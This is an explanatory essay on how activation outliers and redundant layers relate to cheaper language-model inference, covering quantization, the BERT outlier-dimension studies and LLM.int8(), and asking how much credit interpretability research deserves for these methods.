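# Activation outliers, redundant layers and cheaper inference: what interpretability contributed

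## What inference costs, and what it means to credit a finding

Inference is the computation a trained language model performs each time someone uses it. A developer trains a model once but runs it for every word of every reply, so the cost of inference determines how many people a given set of chips can serve and whether a model fits on a machine its user owns. Most interpretability research, which studies what happens inside these models, has no direct bearing on that cost. But two observations about transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have long been associated with cheaper inference. The first is that a few coordinates of a model's internal vectors have values far larger than the rest, which makes it hard to run the model in low-precision numbers. The second is that intermediate layers often already hold the prediction the last layer will give, so engineers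 might skip or delete some of the layers in between. How much of the saving engineers owe to interpretability is a separate question, and it matters to a debate over whether publishing interpretability work speeds up AI development.

### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers: 8,192 of them in LLaMA 3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. This vector is the token's first hidden state, and a stack of layers (80 in LLaMA 3-70B) then revises it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the revision as a series of additions to a running sum, the residual stream, a view they take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework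 for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward network.

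Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors from a token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. These matrices hold about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

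After the last layer, the unembedding rescales the hidden state with a final normalization and uses a matrix to convert it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software samples a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

The additive design matters for both observations. Every layer takes in and puts out a vector of the same width, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to any layer's hidden state and get a prediction. The logit lens does this, though whether the prediction is any good has to be tested. Deleting a layer removes two terms from a sum, and the next layer still gets an input of the right shape. A coordinate that picks up a very large value early on keeps it until a later layer subtracts it.

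### Fetching weights and multiplying by them

The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so inference software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of reprocessing the entire text for every new token. Inference then has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and fills the cache. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before it.

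The two phases use the same weights but run into different limits. A chip must fetch weights from memory before it can multiply by them, and the number of operations it performs per byte fetched is called arithmetic intensity. Every chip has a break-even intensity, equal to its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. For the example GPU in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), this is 142.51 operations per byte. Work below the break-even value is memory-bound, meaning the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives, and work above it is compute-bound, meaning arithmetic is the bottleneck.

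*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives when arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits a transformer's speed. For a batch of $B$ tokens and a weight matrix with $D$ rows and $F$ columns, all in 16-bit numbers, the multiplication takes $2BDF$ operations. If $B$ is small next to $D$ and $F$, the chip has to fetch about $2DF$ bytes, nearly all of them weights. The intensity is therefore about $B$ operations per byte. Google's TPU v5e performs 197 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 820 billion bytes a second, a ratio of 240, so about 240 tokens have to share each fetch of the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit. An ordinary prompt easily supplies that many tokens. Decode produces only one token per request per step, so an operator would need 240 requests in progress at once.

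Measurements fit the estimate reasonably well. In *SARATHI* (2023), a decoded token took up to 200 times as long to process as a prefilled one at a batch size of one, and decode started to become compute-intensive only at a batch size of 256. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode in Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. It adds that prefill also moves towards the memory limit as models grow sparser, sending each token through only part of their weights. The difference between the two phases is large enough that data centres commonly run them on separate machines, as *HyPAIC* (2026) notes.

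Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache reads per request, because every request has its own cache. For LLaMA 3-70B, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 GB per request with 4,000 tokens of context and 42.9 GB with 128,000. With long contexts or many users, decode therefore stays memory-bound at any batch size, and the chip spends its time reading the cache rather than the weights.

A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB. At 8 bits they take 70 GB, and at 4 bits 35 GB. (The serving chapter of How To Scale Your Model gives 45 GB for the 4-bit case, which appears to be a mistake.) A TPU v5e has 16 GB of memory, so the weights alone need nine chips at 16 bits, five at 8 bits and three at 4 bits.

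Time follows from the same figures. Leaving the cache aside, the textbook's lower bound on one step is

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{bytes of weights}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{2 \times \text{tokens} \times \text{parameters}}{\text{operations per second}}\right).$$

The table applies it to LLaMA 3-70B on sixteen TPU v5e chips. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it runs, including hidden states.

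| Version of the model | Weights | One decoded token, one user | Prefill of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| W16A16, all 80 layers | 140 GB | 10.7 ms | 89 ms |
| W4A16, all 80 layers | 35 GB | 2.7 ms | 89 ms |
| W8A8, all 80 layers | 70 GB | 5.3 ms | 44 ms |
| W16A16, 60 layers | about 105 GB | 8.0 ms | 67 ms |

These ideal values ignore communication between chips and the computation of attention scores, so real systems fall short of them, but the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Four-bit weights make decode four times faster but don't speed up prompt processing, because the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying. To save on arithmetic as well, engineers have to quantize the activations too. The TPU v5e, for example, does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. But the very large values occur in the activations. Removing a quarter of the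 layers cuts memory, fetching and arithmetic by about a quarter. It also shrinks the KV cache by the same fraction, because each layer keeps its own keys and values. Early exit, in which a token skips the remaining layers, saves time but no memory for weights, because the next token may need those layers.

### What rounding does to a row of numbers

None of this is free. Quantization, the storing or multiplying of numbers in fewer bits, means rounding, and rounding loses information. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, a paper on running large models in 8 bits, describe absolute-maximum or "absmax" scaling as the most common method. It finds the largest absolute value in a group of numbers, maps that value to 127, and rounds everything else to a whole number on the same scale:

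$$q_i = \text{round}\left(\frac{127\,x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right).$$

The software multiplies $q_i$ by the scale factor $\max_j|x_j|/127$ to recover an approximation of $x_i$. The scale factor is also the distance between neighbouring values the format can represent. At 4 bits, the largest magnitude maps to 7 instead of 127, so the steps are about eighteen times larger.

So the largest number in the group sets the precision of all the others. Tim Dettmers, the paper's lead author, shows the effect in a blog post with a row of ten values from a hidden state. The table lists each value, the whole number that absmax scaling stores for it, and the value that comes back:

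| Original value | Stored as | Comes back as |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.38 | −1 | −0.53 |
| −0.28 | −1 | −0.53 |
| −0.29 | −1 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −4 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 1 | 0.53 |
| −0.53 | −1 | −0.53 |
| −67.0 | −127 | −67.0 |

The last value forces a step of 67/127, or about 0.53. The first three numbers round to zero. The next three, −0.38, −0.28 and −0.29, all become −0.53, and 0.34 becomes 0.53. Only −2.11, −0.53 and −67 keep their values, the first two because they happen to lie next to a multiple of the step. The mean error over the row is 0.12, about eight times the average of 0.015 that Dettmers gives for vectors without outliers. Without the last entry, the row's largest magnitude would be 2.11, the step 0.017 and the mean error about 0.003. The errors accumulate as a model passes its hidden states through dozens of layers.

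One remedy is to let fewer numbers share a scale factor. The size of the group that shares one is the granularity of the quantization. A group can be a whole tensor (the full matrix of numbers), one token's row, one channel, or a small block of neighbouring values. If Dettmers's row, which contains the −67, shares a scale with a row without outliers, both get steps of 0.53. Giving each row its own scale lets the row without outliers keep its fine steps, but Dettmers's row still has steps of 0.53.

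A scale for each hidden dimension would isolate the outlier, and the reason engineers do not simply use one lies in how matrices multiply. The output for token $t$ and output column $j$ is a sum over the hidden dimensions $i$:

$$y_{tj} = \sum_i x_{ti}\,w_{ij} \approx s_t\, s_j \sum_i q(x_{ti})\,q(w_{ij}).$$

A scale $s_t$ for the token and a scale $s_j$ for the weight column both factor out of the sum, so the chip can compute the sum entirely in fast integer arithmetic. A scale for dimension $i$ would have to stay inside the sum, and the chip would have to apply it to every term. Outlier dimensions call for this kind of scale because they are large in the same coordinate for token after token. Using small blocks is a compromise, in which the chip applies a scale once per block of terms. A 16-bit scale for every 32 numbers adds half a bit of storage per number.

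Perplexity is the usual test of whether rounding has damaged a model. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a body of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Dettmers and colleagues found the measure robust and very sensitive to quantization damage. It doesn't directly measure usefulness, though, and many papers add scores on question-answering or reasoning tasks. In *EfficientLLM*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that 4-bit quantization cut memory by a factor of up to 3.9, with an average drop in task scores of 3–5%. They consider the drop minimal, which seems generous for some of the models. The score of one model with 14 billion parameters fell from 0.4719 to 0.4361,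 a relative drop of 7.6%.

### Who gets the credit

How much credit interpretability deserves for a finding depends first on what the word covers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The broad technical use includes any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow technical use requires a causal account of how the model gets from input to output. The other two uses are cultural. People apply the label either to work from one particular community, which grew out of AI safety, or to the whole field. These cultural uses classify papers by their authors' community, which helps little in judging what a paper contributed.

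Two senses of "interpretability" are enough for questions of credit. In the broad sense, it is any study of a model's internals, including an engineer plotting activations to find out why an 8-bit model broke. In the narrow sense, it is work whose main aim is to explain how the model computes. A purely descriptive study can qualify under this narrow sense because it depends on aim, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow definition depends on causal method. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) also goes by aim, and counts work meant to deepen understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. Aims can be mixed. Dettmers recalls going to a conference with two pitches for his paper, one about the quantization method and one about how outliers change the way transformers function.

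In the broad sense, interpretability gets credit almost by definition, because nearly every paper on quantizing activations examines some activations. Whether it deserves credit is an open question only in the narrow sense.

Citations don't settle how much credit interpretability deserves either. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two major language-processing conferences and surveyed 138 people in the field. Papers on efficient methods were among those that cited interpretability and analysis work more often than most. Yet of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability, 28 showed no strong influence from any such work, while 22 showed a strong influence from at least one. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential papers acknowledge these findings without being driven by them, which is perhaps a little harsh given the 22. Most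 respondents thought that progress from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower but still possible without interpretability findings. They rated the engineering of large language models as the least affected of five subfields, and 31% called interpretability unimportant for it. The sample leans towards doctoral students and included only one industry practitioner who was not a researcher, so it is a better guide to opinion in universities than to practice in companies.

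Averages over a whole field cannot show where a particular method came from. That requires asking the same four questions about each case separately.

1. **Who made the finding, and for what purpose?** Someone debugging a failed 8-bit run and someone trying to explain attention can come across the same huge value. Only the second is doing interpretability in the narrow sense.
2. **Did the method's authors cite the finding as their reason?** This is weak evidence by itself, since introductions tidy up history and a citation costs nothing. Dates are harder to argue with: a method that came first owes nothing to a finding that came later.
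3. **Does the method fail without it?** An experimenter can remove the part of a method that relies on the finding and see whether perplexity rises. The result concerns how the method works, whatever its history, and a method may well depend on a fact that its own authors discovered along the way.
4. **Did a method that ignored the finding do as well?** Suppose that smaller blocks, or a plain trial-and-error search over which layers to delete, reach the same perplexity on the same model at the same size. The finding may then have saved somebody time, or explained why the cruder method works, but the cheaper inference was available without it.

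## 2019 to 2021: large values in a few dimensions of BERT

Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups found unusually large values in a few dimensions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One group wanted to run BERT in 8 bits. The others wanted to understand its hidden states or find out which parts they could remove. BERT reads a whole passage at once rather than generating text, and each token can attend to tokens on both sides. It learns by guessing masked words. Users then fine-tune it for a task such as judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The base version has 12 layers, 768 numbers in each hidden state and 110 million parameters. Most of the studies also cover RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT.

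One component, layer normalization or LayerNorm, comes up in nearly all of them. Each time attention or the feed-forward network adds its output to the residual stream, BERT rescales the sum. For coordinate $j$ of a hidden state $x$, LayerNorm computes

$$y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's 768 values. The model learns a scaling factor $\gamma_j$ and a bias $\beta_j$ for each coordinate and uses the same pair for every token. An extreme pair can therefore make the same coordinate extreme in all of them.

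### Hidden states in a narrow cone

The earliest paper in the group, *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019), is about the directions of word vectors, and its abstract doesn't mention single dimensions. It studied models with weight tying, which use the same matrix to look up a token's first vector and to score the next token. After ordinary training, most of the word vectors lay in a narrow cone, which limits how well the model can tell words apart. The training objective pushes a token's vector away from most others, and the effect is related to most words being rare. Gao and colleagues added a penalty on the similarity between word vectors and got better results in language modelling and translation. *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues) later proved that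 the penalty doesn't always prevent the cone.

In the same year, Kawin Ethayarajh found a similar cone in the hidden states of BERT and OpenAI's text generator GPT-2. He measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the last layer of GPT-2, almost any two words had a similarity close to 1.

A large part of this came from one or two coordinates. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) ran 20,000 sentences through BERT and RoBERTa and recorded which dimensions held each hidden state's largest and smallest values. In BERT, the smallest value was in dimension 557 for 96.6% of the vectors. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 had the largest value in every vector, and dimension 77 had the smallest in 88%. Setting these coordinates to zero made the cone nearly disappear.

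Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, worked out how much each dimension adds to the similarity. The cosine is a sum over dimensions,

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so each dimension has a definite share. They averaged the shares over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of BERT a single dimension supplied 88% of the average similarity, and in layer 11 of XLNet, another model of similar size, 99.6%. Three dimensions supplied 97% in the last layer of GPT-2. In two older sets of word vectors that take no account of context, no dimension supplied more than 11%.

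In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. That dimension adds about 32,400 to the squared length of the vector, and the other 767 together add roughly 460. With absmax scaling to 8 bits, a value of 180 would force steps of 1.4, and most of the other entries would round to zero. Timkey and van Schijndel, who don't discuss quantization, were worried that researchers using cosine similarity to study what a model represents end up measuring one to five dimensions.

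They remedied this by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, after which similarities between word vectors agreed better with human judgements in almost every layer. This gives each dimension its own scale, which is easy to apply to stored vectors but slow to apply inside a matrix multiplication. Luo and colleagues instead set the outliers to zero, which raised BERT's correlation with human ratings from 58.6 to 63.1 on one test of sentence similarity.

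### Forty-eight parameters

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that BERT depends on its outliers. Earlier work had shown that engineers can delete 30 to 40% of BERT's weights without much harm, and Kovaleva and colleagues were using deletion to analyse the model. They looked for dimensions in which both $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ lay at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean, in at least half of the layers. (They loosened the threshold for RoBERTa and the share of layers for BERT-large.) BERT-base had two such dimensions, 308 and 381. RoBERTa's included 77 and 588, the pair that Luo and colleagues had found by another method. BERT's dimensions don't match Luo's 557, presumably because the two groups used different copies of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that the outliers are in different dimensions in copies from different repositories.

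They then set $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ to zero in every layer, which zeroes that coordinate of the hidden state for every token. Doing this for two dimensions in all twelve layers of BERT-base changes 48 of its 110 million parameters. The table gives the loss on masked words from Wikipedia, with the same number of randomly chosen dimensions zeroed as a control.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Loss, intact model | Loss, random dimensions zeroed | Loss, outlier dimensions zeroed |
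|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |

When the outliers are removed, the results convert to a rise in perplexity from 10 to 93 for BERT-base and from about 7 to more than 2,500 for RoBERTa. In a paragraph about the film *Ghostbusters*, RoBERTa without its outliers filled the gaps with nonsense and also garbled unmasked words.

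Zeroing both dimensions also lowered BERT's scores on GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks that researchers commonly use to test it. When the dimensions were zeroed after fine-tuning, scores fell by at least 8.6 points on every task. They fell by 27.9 points on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and by 44.1 points on a sentence-similarity task. Zeroing random pairs of dimensions lowered scores by at most 1.1 points. But when Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the outliers before fine-tuning, BERT lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so a model can learn to manage without them if it gets some training.

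Zeroing the two outlier dimensions in BERT-base, 48 parameters in total, raised the loss to 4.53. Zeroing 48 parameters chosen by size raised it less. The loss rose to 2.74 when the 24 largest scaling factors and their biases were zeroed, and to 3.42 when the 24 largest biases and their scaling factors were. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which seems to depend on the extreme values recurring at the same position in layer after layer.

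This also helps to reconcile *BERT Busters* with the papers that found the outliers harmless. Luo and colleagues zeroed coordinates in vectors already extracted from the model, so the change could not affect later layers, and classifiers trained on those vectors lost half a point at most. Timkey and van Schijndel intervened inside the model, but only in the last four layers and one layer at a time. They found hardly any change in the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. In *BERT Busters*, zeroing the outliers in the last layer alone likewise had little effect, and the damage grew as more layers were included.

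GPT-2 was the most robust of the models in *BERT Busters*. Removing the dimension that mattered most raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, though zeroing six dimensions multiplied its perplexity by more than 300. Kovaleva and colleagues also trained a BERT-medium from scratch and saw an outlier begin to form after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss began to fall. They list attacks on deployed models, pruning and better initialization as possible uses of their finding, but don't list quantization.

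### The same values in an 8-bit BERT

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, wanted BERT to run on devices with little memory and power. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021), they fine-tuned BERT-base on eight GLUE tasks and rounded all weights and activations to 8 bits, with one scale per tensor. The average score fell from 83.06 to 71.03, and accuracy on QNLI, a yes-or-no task, fell from 91.58% to 52.32%, barely better than guessing. Rounding only the weights did no harm, so the drop came from rounding the activations.

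To find out which activations lowered accuracy when rounded, they rounded all of them and then exempted one kind at a time. With everything rounded, MNLI accuracy was 42.67%. Exempting the attention weights raised it to 50.35%, and most other exemptions did less. Exempting the residual stream's sum just after the feed-forward network raised it to 82.56%, close to the original 84.91%. Exempting that sum in layers 10 and 11 alone raised it to 81.24%.

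Bondarenko and colleagues then plotted the values in layer 11. The output of the feed-forward network had a far wider range than its input because values in a few dimensions lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. These dimensions were the same across texts. Using a single scale wide enough to include the outliers means rounding the ordinary values too coarsely, while a narrower scale cuts the outliers off. The same problem appeared in BERT-large, RoBERTa and two smaller related models.

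The large values tended to occur at the separator, a token that marks the end of a sentence in BERT's input. In one attention head of layer 11, most tokens attended to the separator, and a few coordinates of the query and key vectors accounted for nearly all of that preference. *What Does BERT Look At?*, a 2019 study by Kevin Clark and colleagues, had reported that heads often put more than half of their attention on such special tokens. Clark and colleagues argued that this lets a head do nothing when the pattern it has learned to detect is absent. Drawing on that study, Bondarenko and colleagues hypothesized that the outliers help heads to do this, but their evidence at the time was thin, because it consisted of a picture of one head's attention on one text.

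They tried three fixes.

- **Mixed precision.** They kept 36 of the 161 sets of activations they quantize in 16 bits, including the troublesome sums, and everything else in 8.
- **Scales for groups of dimensions.** Instead of giving each of the 768 dimensions its own scale, Bondarenko and colleagues split them into six groups with one scale each, so that the chip computes six integer sums and rescales each of them once. They first sorted the dimensions by range, which puts the outliers in the same group.
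- **Quantization-aware training.** They simulated the rounding during fine-tuning, so that the model could adapt to it.

| Version of BERT-base | GLUE average | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit weights and activations | 83.06 | 84.91 | 91.58 |
| 8-bit weights, 32-bit activations | 83.23 | 84.58 | 91.43 |
| 32-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 70.25 | 52.80 | 52.44 |
| 8-bit weights and activations, no fix | 71.03 | 50.31 | 52.32 |
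| Mixed precision | 82.43 | 82.67 | 90.41 |
| Six sorted groups | 82.45 | 81.25 | 91.07 |
| Quantization-aware training | 83.26 | 83.74 | 90.48 |

All three recovered nearly the whole loss. The retrained model scored 0.2 points higher than the original, but the difference is probably noise. Sorting the dimensions helped more when there were fewer groups. It raised MNLI accuracy from 76.43% to 80.64% with three groups, but only from 80.51% to 81.25% with six. The paper shows that a model can stay accurate at 8 bits, but not how much time that saves, because Bondarenko and colleagues didn't measure speed on an actual device.

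Retraining had worked before anyone described the outliers. Q8BERT, an 8-bit BERT from 2019, averaged 82.38 with quantization-aware training, though that average omits MNLI and the method left some operations in 32 bits. Without retraining, Q8BERT averaged 80.13. The advance in 2021 was mainly in methods that need no retraining.

### Who had read whom

When the Qualcomm paper appeared in September 2021, Luo's had been public for ten months and *BERT Busters* for four, so Bondarenko and colleagues could have learned of the outliers from either. They cite neither, nor Gao's paper, nor Timkey and van Schijndel's, which also came out that September. They do cite an earlier pruning study by two of the *BERT Busters* researchers, so they knew some of that group's work. The missing citations don't prove that nobody at Qualcomm had heard of the finding. But the paper describes how the group got from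 a failed 8-bit run, through a process of elimination, to a plot of the values, and none of these steps required the analysis papers. The quantization group most likely found the outliers independently.

Interpretability in the narrow sense contributed to the next step. Clark's study offered a possible explanation for attention to separators, and Bondarenko and colleagues used BertViz, an attention visualization program, to make their picture of the attention head. But none of the three fixes uses that explanation. Mixed precision requires knowing which tensors are sensitive, the grouped scales require the range of each dimension, and retraining requires neither.

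The analysis groups had also worked in parallel. Kovaleva and colleagues describe Luo's study as independent and concurrent, and Luo's revised paper calls theirs contemporaneous. Timkey and van Schijndel cite both studies and Gao, but not the quantization work. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) connected the two lines of research by citing the quantization work of Bondarenko and Dettmers among its reasons for studying outliers.

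### What people thought caused them

By the end of 2021, researchers had good evidence that several transformers had a few outlier dimensions at fixed positions, that these dimensions distorted cosine similarity and 8-bit rounding, and that removing them after training broke BERT. The largest model in these studies, a version of GPT-2, had 770 million parameters; outliers in models above 6 billion were reported in 2022. Researchers had not agreed on the cause. Better-supported explanations of the cause, and models trained without outliers, appeared from 2023 onwards.

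Luo and colleagues attributed the outliers to positional embeddings, the vectors BERT adds to each token's first hidden state to mark its place in the text. The vector for BERT's first position already had its minimum in dimension 557, and they argued that LayerNorm then spread the extreme value to every token. To test this, they trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without positional embeddings, and only the version with them developed an outlier. But a RoBERTa without positional embeddings can't tell one word order from another. Its perplexity was 354, against 4.3 for the normal version, so the outlier may have failed to appear because the model had learned so little.

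Kovaleva and colleagues attributed the effect to LayerNorm's scaling factors and biases, but said they didn't know why these grew. Bondarenko and colleagues suspected that the cause was the architecture combined with long training that never penalized large activations. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first token of a text. They listed token frequency, LayerNorm and position as separate explanations that no one had yet unified.

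Puccetti and colleagues found that in BERT and RoBERTa, the size of a token's value in an outlier dimension correlated with how common the token was in the training data, far more strongly than in random dimensions. When they zeroed the outliers in BERT, the heads of layer 10 stopped concentrating on special tokens and punctuation in the example they show. Across 1,500 other passages, tokens with large outlier values tended to be the ones that other tokens attended to. This is better evidence for Bondarenko's hypothesis than the Qualcomm paper had, although zeroing the outliers harms the whole model and could have disturbed attention indirectly.

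To test causation, Puccetti and colleagues trained three BERT-medium models on differently prepared text. Zeroing the worst outlier lowered the MNLI score by 12.7 points in the model trained on ordinary text, but by only 2.4 points in the model trained on text with many common words swapped for random rare ones. That fits the frequency account, but the second model also scored about three points lower before any zeroing, and the researchers concede that its poorer quality may explain part of the difference. The third model's text had about a tenth as many separators, and zeroing its worst outlier lowered the score by 31.8 points. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one strong outlier depends on it more.

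They also looked for outliers in models that don't process language. They found none in a protein model or an audio model, and attributed this to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But an image model did have outliers, and zeroing two dimensions lowered its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Since an image model has no vocabulary of common and rare words, word frequency can't fully explain the outliers.

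## 2022: LLM.int8() and the outlier dimensions of large models

The studies of BERT and its relatives covered models with up to 770 million parameters. By the summer of 2022, researchers could obtain Meta's OPT text generators, with up to 175 billion parameters, and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion. At 16 bits, the weights of the largest OPT model or BLOOM take about 350 GB, more than a server with eight 40 GB GPUs can hold. In August, Dettmers and colleagues published LLM.int8(), a method meant to halve that memory by running such models in 8 bits, with no retraining and no loss of quality. Earlier 8-bit methods for transformers lost some accuracy, usually needed tuning, and covered only models with fewer than 350 million parameters.

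Dettmers and colleagues tested the best existing 8-bit quantization method on OPT models, using four tasks that require common sense or reading comprehension. The smaller 8-bit models performed about as well as their 16-bit versions. At 6.7 billion parameters and above, the 8-bit models did worse, and the largest did no better than guessing. To find out why, they examined the hidden states.

### Six dimensions out of 4,096

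They examined ten models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters: four versions of GPT-2, five models that Meta trained with its fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. The models were trained with three different sets of training software, so a software bug was unlikely to have produced the pattern.

LLM.int8() counts a hidden dimension as an outlier if its values reach a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. All three thresholds were chosen by trial and error. The magnitude threshold is 6 because perplexity stopped getting worse once all values that large were given special treatment. The other two were set so that only one dimension qualified in the smallest model. The table shows eight of the ten models. Perplexity is measured on C4, a collection of web text, and the last column gives the median value of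 each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
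| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

In the model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 of these extreme values, all in the same 6 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Values in the other dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5.

Dettmers and colleagues report that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers suddenly spread to every layer and to three-quarters of the token positions. But the two models on either side of that gap are GPT-J and a fairseq model, which different groups trained with different software. Among the fairseq models alone, the spread could happen anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

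Dettmers and colleagues also found that the shift looks less sudden when plotted against perplexity, with the share of affected layers rising smoothly and roughly exponentially as perplexity falls. They concluded that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, and that size is only one of several things that improve prediction. The number of outlier dimensions fits this view because it never falls as perplexity improves, but it can fall as size increases. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters has fewer than the fairseq model with 1.3 billion. The evidence for smoothness isn't strong, though, because the curve is interpolated between only ten models.

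To test whether the models depend on these values, the researchers set the outlier dimensions to zero and let the change run through the whole network. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% when they zeroed seven random dimensions. They also measured attention while zeroing the outliers in one layer at a time, so that errors could not build up. On average, the largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20%. The drop was about as large in the smallest GPT-2 (from 45% to 19%) as in the 13-billion-parameter model (from 37% to 16%). Small models therefore rely on their outlier dimensions too, as Kovaleva and colleagues had found for BERT.

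### Two multiplications instead of one

LLM.int8() has two parts. The first, vector-wise scaling, uses one scale per token and one per weight column. This takes little compute but doesn't help with outlier dimensions, because nearly every token's row contains one.

The second part, mixed-precision decomposition, takes the outlier dimensions out of the 8-bit multiplication. Let $O$ be the set of hidden dimensions in which at least one activation has a magnitude above 6. The output for token $t$ and column $j$ is then

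$$y_{tj} \approx \sum_{i\in O} x_{ti}\,w_{ij} \;+\; s_t\,s_j \sum_{i\notin O} q(x_{ti})\,q(w_{ij}).$$

The chip computes the first sum in 16 bits without rounding to integers. It computes the second in fast integer arithmetic, applies the two scales, and adds the two results. The scales now depend only on the remaining values, so the steps are fine enough for them. More than 99.9% of the values still go through the 8-bit multiplication, because $O$ has at most seven members in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

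The software finds $O$ afresh for each input, using only the magnitude threshold of 6. The criteria about layers and token positions are part of the analysis, not the method. The method relies on the analysis's finding that large values line up in a few columns. Engineers had kept outliers in higher precision before, and *PreQuant* (2023), a later quantization paper, traces the idea to 2018 work by Park and colleagues. But scattered outliers are hard for hardware to process efficiently. *ZeroQuant* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that an earlier method for transformers, which stored individual outliers in 32 bits, could hardly run faster on ordinary chips, because their parallel units don't handle mixed number types efficiently. When the outliers fill whole columns, the chip can do two ordinary matrix multiplications instead.

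Dettmers and colleagues cite most of the earlier outlier research, including the papers by Luo, Kovaleva, Timkey, Puccetti and Bondarenko. They say the insights from their own analysis were critical to developing the decomposition.

### What each part contributes

The paper compares several 8-bit schemes on the fairseq models. Row-wise scaling gives each token its own scale but uses a single scale for the weight matrix. Zeropoint scaling adds an offset so that the 8-bit integers cover exactly the range from the smallest to the largest value.

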